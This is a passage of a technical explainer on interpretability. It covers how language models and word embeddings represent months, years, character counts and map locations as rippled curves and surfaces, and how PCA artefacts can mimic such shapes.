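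Word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, are the simplest case. Karkada and other researchers showed in an earlier paper that training such a model is approximately equivalent to choosing vectors whose dot products match $M$. If the part of $M$ for the months is circulant, the month vectors must form a circle with higher-frequency waves added to it.

With an exponential fall-off, the size of each wave has a simple formula. Place the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a full cycle has length 2, and let

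$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_{m} e^{-|\Delta x + 2m|/\sigma}$$

where $m$ runs over all whole numbers. The sum is needed because "January" near "April" could refer to the January before, the January after or one further away. When the concept has many values, the amplitude of the $n$-th wave is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}, \qquad k_n = \pi n$$

For a width of $\sigma = 1$, each exponential falls by a factor of $e$ over half a year:

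| Times round the circle | $k_n$ | Amplitude $a_n$ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | 6.28 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 3 | 9.42 | 0.15 | 7% |

The second wave is about half the size of the first, which is why the saddle is easy to see in three dimensions. Increasing the width barely changes this, because the amplitudes approach the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, and the first circle's share of the variance never exceeds $6/\pi^2$, or 61%. A very small width makes the first few amplitudes nearly equal, because each month resembles only itself and all months are about equally far apart.

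In this account, the ripples are the higher-frequency waves, and they appear because an exponential has a sharp peak at zero that slow waves can't reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ripples in their character-count curve exist because they help the model pack many distinguishable values efficiently into few dimensions.

### Years have ends

The year 1700 has no neighbour on its far side, and it is not next to 2020. The similarity matrix for years is still constant along each diagonal, but its rows no longer wrap round, so the derivation for cycles fails at the edges. Karkada and colleagues solve the problem for an exponential fall-off. The components are still waves, but they alternate between $\sin(kx)$ and $\cos(kx)$ minus its mean, and they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. For the odd-numbered components, $k$ has to satisfy

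$$\tan k = -\sigma k$$

and a similar condition fixes the even ones. With $\sigma = 1$, the first three values of $k$ are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, which correspond to 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first component therefore increases through most of the range, the second rises and falls once, and the third changes direction several times.

Plotting component 1 against component 2 gives an arch. Other pairs give Lissajous curves, the looping figures that a point traces when it swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another. The first component covers 0.65 of a cycle, so it peaks shortly before the end of the range and then turns back, which bends the tips of the arch inwards. Such an arch can easily be mistaken for a circle, as the curve of years in GPT-2 was.

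Karkada and colleagues estimated the width from the co-occurrence counts, without looking at the vectors, and the predicted curves closely matched the Wikipedia embeddings for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. When they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 dates followed Lissajous curves too. The embeddings of years have small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they are not interchangeable with others. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have the same general shapes. A two-dimensional version of the approach covers places on a map, and other researchers have extended it to spheres and other symmetries.

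The theory has one known flaw. A matrix of dot products can't have negative eigenvalues, but about half the eigenvalues of the full matrix $M$ on Wikipedia are negative. Trained embeddings reflect the absolute values, so the theory usually gets the overall scale wrong but the frequencies and relative amplitudes right. The theory has not been proved for language models. Karkada and colleagues argue that these models learn simple pair statistics before subtler ones and build on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is that the plots match.

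### Why a linear probe can find the year

If the components are waves, a linear probe that predicts a value's position is adding up waves to approximate the straight line $f(x) = x$. Adding more waves makes the approximation better. For a one-dimensional cycle with many values, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using the first $R$ sine and cosine pairs can achieve

$$\text{error} \le \frac{6}{\pi^2 R}$$

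where the error is a fraction of the total variance in position. Three pairs, or six components, leave at most 20%. The error falls slowly because position on a cycle jumps from its highest value back to its lowest at the point where the cycle restarts, and smooth waves are bad at jumps.

An open-ended concept is much easier to decode because it has no jump. In the example with $\sigma = 1$, the first component alone predicts position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. We should therefore expect near-perfect linear probes, like the one for character counts, whenever similarity falls off smoothly.

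Karkada and colleagues proved the bound for cycles but tested its scaling with the probe for years mentioned earlier. The probe's error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. Once they reached 60 components, as many as there were years in the training set, the probe fitted its training data perfectly and its error on the other years rose sharply.

### The circle without the month pairs

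People often write the months in order, as in "January, February, March", and a model could learn the order from that alone. To test whether the circle comes from such lists, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of $M$ for a pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings closely matched the deleted co-occurrence values.

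Other words carry the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. If many words have a season, the time of year affects a large part of the matrix at once. To model this, suppose word $i$ is most common around time $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ has its peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. Averaging over all times of year gives a co-occurrence rate that depends only on $t_i - t_j$, so the symmetry no longer has to be assumed. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting 144 entries, one for each ordered pair of months, hardly affects them.

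The circle depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. If the two numbers were equal, the embeddings could reproduce the deleted zeros exactly, and the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions, they can represent only the strongest patterns, including the season.

In a smaller experiment, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, again with the month pairs deleted, and recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as helpers instead did not recover it. The reconstruction improved as they added more helper words, up to 100, and seasonal words worked better than random ones. This is convincing evidence that the circle of months reflects the time of year in general, not just a memory of recited lists. The same test would be interesting for weekdays, which probably have fewer helper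 words.

### When compression keeps the circle

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same question through superposition. The usual account of superposition treats interference between features as harmful, but Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features behave differently. Their toy networks tended to keep such features perpendicular and moved them close together when the networks had too few dimensions. With even fewer dimensions, the networks merged the features into a single direction, but merging can't produce a circle of twelve distinct months.

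Prieto and colleagues used text instead of artificial pairs. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia and trained a small network to compress that list into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The network reconstructs word $i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, $w_i$ is its vector, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. It does no harm if those words really do predict word $i$. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas" when both are present. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so "Christmas" doesn't appear by mistake.

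With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they are associated with. PCA of the raw word counts for the months gave the same circle without a network, so the network had preserved a shape already in the text.

Whether a network preserves the shape depends on how many dimensions it has. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations were cyclic, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with between six and ten arranged them in opposed pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature got its own direction and the circle disappeared. In the text networks, the months stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. Penalising large weights during training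 also favours shared structure, because representing words through a few common patterns needs smaller weights than storing each word separately.

Language models are under similar pressure. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 possible tokens and activations of 2,304 numbers, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, compared with ten to one in the text network that produced the circle. Most language models are also trained with a penalty on large weights. So it isn't surprising that the months also form a circle in language models, though a transformer does far more with its activations than reconstruct a list of words.

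### Horseshoes and phantom waves

Similar curves can appear in data that doesn't come from a neural network. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 2005. They measured the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances instead of coordinates, to a version of these distances. This produced two horseshoes, one for each party, with members ordered roughly by ideology along each. Applying PCA directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

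The horseshoe in the politicians' voting data comes from how the method measures dissimilarity. Diaconis and colleagues proved that a horseshoe appears whenever points lie evenly along a line and the method measures dissimilarity as $1 - e^{-d}$, which follows the true distance $d$ over short ranges but levels off over long ones. If the method used the true distances, it would return a straight line. With this measure, far-apart points all have about the same dissimilarity, so no straight line fits and the method returns a curve.

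Their formulas are the same as those for years. Setting $\sigma = 2$ in Karkada and colleagues' conditions for $k$ gives exactly the conditions that Diaconis and colleagues derived for the politicians, after allowing for the different length of the scale. Archaeologists ordering finds by date, ecologists comparing sites at different altitudes, and psychologists had all seen the horseshoe decades earlier. Some ecologists routinely remove it before interpreting their data. The order along the curve is usually real in these cases, although the bend is an artefact.

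Neuroscientists met the same problem as waves in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are copies of one signal shifted in time. The second case is easy to work through, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* does. Suppose every neuron produces the same single bump of activity $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ is early by a small amount $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

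$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

so PCA finds the bump and then its slope, which goes up and then down. A further term would add another wiggle. There is only one bump in the data, yet the components look like a series of faster and faster waves.

The most sobering example is pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes each step in a random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position at step $t$ of $n$ on component $k$ is proportional to

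$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and the component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A plot of the two is a neat parabola, and other pairs of components give Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves.

A random walk forms a curve with ripples for the same reason that years do. Nearby points on the walk share nearly all their previous steps, so they are close together, and the expected squared distance between points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. If a network moved its activation in a fresh random direction for each successive year, the years would still form a smooth, rippled curve and pass every test of order. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* similarly warns that, in plots that follow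 activations from layer to layer, the residual stream can resemble a random walk even if there is no pattern in what the layers add.

### What a wave proves, and how to find out more

Waves in a PCA plot are good evidence that activations become less similar as the concept's values get further apart. A closed circle is also evidence that the two ends of the range are neighbours. Neither is evidence that the model calculates with sines and cosines, because PCA would produce the same plot for a model that never used them.

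Shuffling the labels is a poor test because it destroys the similarity between neighbours, so any smooth curve will beat the shuffled versions. An equally smooth random curve is a fairer comparison. Six components captured 95% of the variance in the character-count curve, but the first six components of a long random walk would capture 91%. The percentage alone is therefore very weak evidence of a special low-dimensional shape.

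Which frequencies dominate can also help show whether smoothness explains the waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists the usual signs of phantom oscillations: a separate frequency on each component and more variance at lower frequencies. It checks for them in a network trained on nuclear physics data. The network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. An even-odd split is the fastest wave that whole numbers allow, so smoothness can't explain it. Smoothness also can't explain the waves in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, because its main frequencies were all 14 or higher and smoothness would have favoured 1, 2 and 3. This argument doesn't rule out smoothness as the cause of the slow waves found for months and years.

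Another control is to remove the correlations from the training data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition and another to identify the compass quadrant in which one US city lies relative to another, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no number or city appeared with any particular other more often than with the rest. The first network still formed circles and the second still formed a map, so the task must have produced them. Prieto and colleagues call quantities that a network represents in this way, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, value-coding features. They contrast them with presence-coding features, which indicate only whether something, such as the word "March", is present.

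They then removed parts of the vectors and measured accuracy:

| What remained | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Although the value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the space, both networks relied on them almost entirely, and a PCA plot could not have established this reliance.

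The origin of a shape doesn't settle whether a language model uses it. The circle of months almost certainly comes from text, but a model may still learn to calculate with it, since gradient descent can exploit any structure already there. Patching experiments by Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral and Llama take the day or month from the plane of the circle. To show that a model computes with waves, researchers would have to go further and delete one frequency at a time, or trace how later weights combine the sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

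## Counting characters in a line of text

Gurnee and colleagues produced the most complete trace of this kind in a commercial language model when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They found the curve that represents character counts, altered it to see how the output changed, and then followed it through the model's weights to the final prediction.

### The line-break task

Court rulings, old emails and source code often have lines that end at a fixed width. A person can see how close a line is to the edge of the page, but a model receives only tokens, whose ID numbers don't show how many characters they contain. Suppose a text is wrapped at 50 characters and its current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line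 first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

To predict a line break correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Varying the width makes it possible to tell a curve for the count from a curve for the number of characters remaining. If every line had 150 characters, the two numbers would always add up to 150, so the same curve could represent either one.

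The 150 centroids form a twisting curve. In the first three principal components it resembles a helix, and in the next three it has a more complicated twist. Together, the six components capture 95% of the variance.

A dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE), divides the same curve into overlapping stretches. Ten of its features respond to the character count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two features are active, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve in much the same way, so this division is probably not an accident of one training run.

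### Removing and replacing the count

Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses this six-dimensional subspace. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activation in the main components of the count, at a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and barely changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size.

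The second experiment changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x^* = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centroid for a count of $c$. They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the count on "also" six characters behind the count on "called". As they varied $c$, Haiku's prediction of a line break changed too, and changing only the six components was enough.

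Unlike the weekday patching, the deletion also shows that the model needs the subspace for its task.

Neither experiment shows that the shape of the curve matters, though. If Haiku stored the 150 counts as scattered points in six dimensions, deleting the subspace would still harm its line breaks, and swapping one point for another would still move the breaks. The evidence that Haiku uses the shape comes from the attention heads that read the curve.

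### A linear probe that works too well

A linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the counts lie on a curve. The direction such a probe uses can account for very little of the variance in the activations.

For example, take a helix with the coordinates

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 0.5\,t)$$

where $t$ runs from −1 to 1 while $\theta$ makes several complete turns. A probe that reads the third coordinate recovers $t$ perfectly, so its $R^2$ is 1. But the variance is 0.5 on each of the first two axes and only 0.083 on the third. The direction that the probe found contains 8% of the variance, and the circular motion contains the rest.

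An $R^2$ of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about 5 characters if counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a set of 150 probes, one for each count, which had a typical error of 5 characters too. If eight characters remain on the line and the next word has ten, an error of that size could easily change whether the model starts a new line, so the model benefits from refining its estimate in later layers.

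Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes and patching, but made little progress. Until they studied the dictionary features, they had not realised that the current character count and the line width were separate quantities, or that the model stored the width only on the line-break tokens. A researcher who varies the wrong quantity, or reads the activations at the wrong token, can miss a very clean curve.

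### Why the curve ripples

A model that has to tell 42 characters from 60 would ideally give those counts perpendicular vectors, while allowing the vectors for 42 and 43 to be similar. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector can be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. This is impossible with only a few dimensions, and the best compromise has ripples, meaning that the similarity between two vectors rises and falls as their counts get further apart.

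To see why, imagine the 150 counts on a closed loop and keep only the five strongest components of this ideal arrangement. By the wave argument in the previous section, these are a constant, a wave that goes round once and a wave that goes round twice. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, all three kinds of component have nearly equal strength, and the similarity of two counts separated by an angle $\Delta$ becomes

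$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

| Distance between counts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.00 |
| 44 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls to zero, goes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the centroids, the probes and the dictionary features. In a plot of the curve, the same faster waves appear as ripples.

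They also produced this shape without PCA. In a simulation, they placed 100 particles on a sphere in six dimensions. Each particle attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side along the loop and repelled all the others. The particles settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two cycles of ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, much like the bent loops that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours and dates. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more.

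This packing account is compatible with the explanation from word statistics, because both derive ripples from similarity that falls off with distance. For months, the fall-off comes from the texts that mention them. But text doesn't state each character's position in the line, so Haiku has to build the curve for counts itself. After each of the first few layers, the peak of similarity gets narrower and the rings get higher, as we should expect if the network is bending the curve further to separate neighbouring counts. This doesn't prove that the curve is the best possible one, because the simulation is a simple model whose forces the researchers chose.

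### Uses for the extra dimensions

If a model stored the count as distance along a ray, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before most steps, which removes differences in length. A curve avoids the problem because every count can have a vector of length one. If 150 counts are evenly spaced around a plain circle, neighbouring counts are about 0.042 apart. If the curve instead combines three equally strong waves in six dimensions, going round once, twice and three times, neighbouring counts are about 0.09 apart. The vectors are the same length, but each step is about twice as easy to detect.

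Extra dimensions also let a single linear step compute more functions of the count. Modell and colleagues illustrate this with a value $z$ between 0 and 1. On a simple arc, a linear readout can recover $z$, but it can't compute most other functions of $z$. Suppose the representation instead has separate coordinates proportional to $1$, $z$, $z^2$ and so on up to $z^p$, with one more coordinate to keep its length at one. A linear readout can then compute any polynomial of degree $p$, at a cost of $p+2$ dimensions. For instance, the readout

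$$z^2 - 0.8z + 0.16 = (z-0.4)^2$$

is lowest at $z = 0.4$ and rises on both sides. If $z$ is the count divided by 150, this readout singles out lines with 60 characters. On a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall, so it could never single out a value in the middle.

The third benefit is rotation, and it is the one that Gurnee and colleagues saw Haiku use most directly.

### Comparing the count with the line width

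At each line-break token, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended as a position on another rippled curve. A few attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, then detect when the current character count is getting close to that width.

An attention head decides where to look by comparing vectors. It multiplies the activation at the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the activation at each earlier token by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more the head attends to that earlier token. In a simplified version with one circle, suppose the matrices place count $i$ and width $k$ at

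$$q_i = \big(\cos\omega(i+\varepsilon),\ \sin\omega(i+\varepsilon)\big), \qquad k_k = \big(\cos\omega k,\ \sin\omega k\big)$$

Their dot product is

$$q_i\cdot k_k = \cos\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The head has rotated the count curve forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, and the same rotation works for every line width. If the count and the width were single numbers on two lines, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep rising with the count without ever peaking near the boundary.

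The ripples make this comparison more sensitive to small mismatches. If one turn of the circle covers 150 characters, a mismatch of ten characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.91. With three equally strong waves, the same mismatch lowers it to 0.63.

Haiku's weights closely match this picture. Gurnee and colleagues found that before the head's matrices are applied, the probes for counts and those for widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. After the matrices are applied, the highest similarities are close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. Another randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

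This is the best evidence that the shape of the curve matters. If the curve is made of waves, a linear map can move each count's point to where the point for a slightly larger count was, by rotating each wave by its own angle. It can't do this to scattered points, and it generally can't do it to the curves from the particle simulation. Packing alone therefore doesn't explain Haiku's curve, which also has to be regular enough for an attention head to rotate.

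One boundary head would not be enough to distinguish every distance from the end of the line, since the first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Two others in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most over different ranges, and the sum of the three differs for each distance. Each head's outputs lie nearly on a straight line, but the sums form a curve in two dimensions. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace again mainly harmed line-break prediction, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction for the aluminum prompt.

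### Whether the next word fits

At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces. If each curve is straightened for simplicity, remaining space $i$ is at $(i, 0)$ and word length $j$ is at $(0, j)$, and the activation contains their sum, $(i, j)$. The word is too long when $j > i$, so a straight boundary separates the cases where the model should break the line from those where it should write the word.

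The perpendicular arrangement keeps the two numbers distinguishable. If both used the same direction with the same sign, eight characters of remaining space and a three-letter word would give the same sum as three characters of remaining space and an eight-letter word.

Gurnee and colleagues found a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. A position where the line should break scored higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from Haiku predicting a different next word. Their account is least complete here, because it doesn't cover how the model handles words made of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. One natural method would be to add the probability of every word that's too long for the line to the probability of a line break, but Haiku doesn't seem to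 do this.

### Building the count, and fooling it

Haiku constructs the curve mainly with attention heads, which affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. In the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the previous line break. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore gives a rough token count, which the head converts into characters at about four per token. It then corrects the estimate if the recent tokens were unusually long or short.

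Each head in the first layer contributes almost a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so their sum forms the curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

This explanation led to a test that plots of activations alone would not have suggested. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@". In listings of code changes, this string marks a point where it can make sense to start counting. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, divided the heads' attention between the string and the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

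The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most left a line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly strings from code, sharply lowered its probability from the original 0.79, and these tended to be the ones that diverted the attention of the counting heads. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used it to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

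### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the sweep on open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, trained a probe at each layer, and applied PCA to the centroids at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
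| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models show smooth, ordered curves, and features in the available SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 respond to overlapping ranges of counts, as in Haiku. Size doesn't explain which models can do the task, since GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the difference comes from how much formatted text was in each model's training data.

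The probes are less accurate than in the original experiment and work best in later layers, and three components are usually enough where Haiku needed six. Part of the difference may come from using a single line width. When the width is fixed, the character count determines the number of characters remaining, so a probe trained on the count may do best at a layer where the model has already computed the distance to the boundary. Repeating the experiment with mixed widths would help test this explanation.

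Probe scores are also a poor guide to how well a model handles line breaks. The probe on Gemma-3-4B has an $R^2$ of only 0.49, but every Gemma 3 model tested got at least 63.9% of line breaks right.

On the T-Tech web page for the project, Sinii and Balagansky also measured how fast the curve turns in its first two principal components. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, it makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width. PCA gives roughly one slow turn over the whole range for any smooth curve, so this needn't mean that these models track the count with a repeating cycle of that length.

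These experiments only observed the models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened in Llama-3.1-8B. They found a similar helix at layer 5, and deleting its three components sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. So at least one open model also depends on the subspace to break lines accurately.

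They then asked whether a neater helix would make the model better at the task. They fine-tuned Llama to move its activations towards an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

The untidy helix seems to have caused only a small part of the original model's error, though its subspace can still be necessary for the task. When Todd and colleagues copied the tidier helix from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the error only fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training also improved performance on the task while hardly changing the helix. Training towards the helix must therefore have improved something else as well, perhaps the way later layers receive the count.

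### Counting down to other limits

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes one task in one model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a very similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They began by asking the model for a sentence of, say, ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 read the requested length, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches.

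The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers wrote prompts containing two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The model predicts that the third string will have the same length, which it stores in its activations at the punctuation that closes the earlier strings. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

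In PCA plots, the target lengths in the heads' keys form one curve and the current positions in their queries form another. The curves are aligned so that each position is closest to the target length equal to it. As the gap between position and target length grows, their similarity oscillates, as in Haiku. In one of the three heads, the alignment is shifted so that earlier positions match longer targets, much like the offset in a boundary head.

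Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them over a large collection of text to look for other uses. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, embedded tweets, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses, so they show the variety of contexts but not how common each one is. Even so, two separately trained models would be unlikely to arrive at such similar pairs of curves if the arrangement weren't useful for comparing lengths.

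### Brackets, indentation and tables

Results are less consistent for other kinds of position. Gurnee and colleagues report rippled curves with ringing in Haiku for table row and column numbers. Bassi and Tomar studied tables, bracket depth and Python indentation in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For table columns, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance between centroids in all three models. Indentation needed two or three components to reach 90%, and table rows needed between one and four, depending on the model.

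Bracket depth is the weakest of these cases. Depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical in the layer described earlier, and the probes got at least 99% of their training examples right but only 53% to 57% of new ones. The probes had probably memorised which bracket tokens tended to occur at which depth.

Bassi and Tomar also tried to measure how much each attention head "twists" a curve. Their score is high when multiplying by $W_Q$ changes the distances between centroids a lot. For indentation, it reached 0.80 in Qwen but no more than 0.33 in Gemma. The higher score doesn't show that Qwen has boundary heads, because a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that did exactly what the simplified boundary head does would score zero. To find such heads, researchers would have to compare the rotated queries with the keys, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

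Bassi and Tomar also replaced the top three components of one token's activation with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation, this lowered probe accuracy by between 49 and 67 percentage points, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. But swapping the information a probe reads is bound to lower its accuracy. Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether the swap changed how the models indented code, so it remains unknown whether the models use these shapes.

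### How the curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with one fixed line width. During training, the model went through a fairly sudden change in which an ordered curve for the character count appeared and the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Chaudhari also deleted the count subspace at different points in training. Early on, this made no difference to the model's predictions, but it did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape. This suggests that the curve is not only a by-product of learning the task some other way.

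The change in the weights resembled an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but slopes down in a few. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting with smaller weights delayed the change. Because there was only one line width, this model didn't need to infer the width or compare it with the count, as Haiku does. The experiment therefore shows how a counting curve can form, but not how boundary heads learn to rotate it.

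## Maps, the night sky and grids learned from a prompt

A year or a character count is a single number, but a location on a map takes two, so the concept manifold for locations should be a surface. Surfaces are harder to identify than curves, because a linear probe can score well whether the surface is flat, crumpled or spherical.

### Latitude and longitude

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Meta's Llama 2 models, recorded the activation on the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. On places not used in training, the probe for the largest model had an $R^2$ of 0.91. Similar probes scored 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. Small neural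 networks did hardly better than the linear probes, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the model represents space linearly.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. A probe could score well even if the model had no map, only a separate direction for each country. It could weight France's direction by France's latitude, and so on for every country, which would put each town at the centre of its country. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they counted the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give a share of 0.5. The share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence for a real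 map, since a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

Even if the model does have a map, the probe can't determine its shape. Imagine that a model places towns evenly over a perfect globe, with latitude $\beta$ and longitude $\theta$ stored as

$$(\cos\beta\cos\theta,\ \cos\beta\sin\theta,\ \sin\beta)$$

The best linear probe would predict latitude with an $R^2$ of 0.99, because $\sin\beta$ is close to a straight line except near the poles. It would get only 0.56 for longitude, which jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. But on a patch the size of the mainland United States, which doesn't contain the jump, both scores would be about 0.99. Either a flat map or a piece of a globe would therefore give a high score for American places.

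Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, approached the problem from the other side. Instead of choosing latitude as the target, Modell's method searches for every function of location that a linear probe can predict. It describes the surface as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

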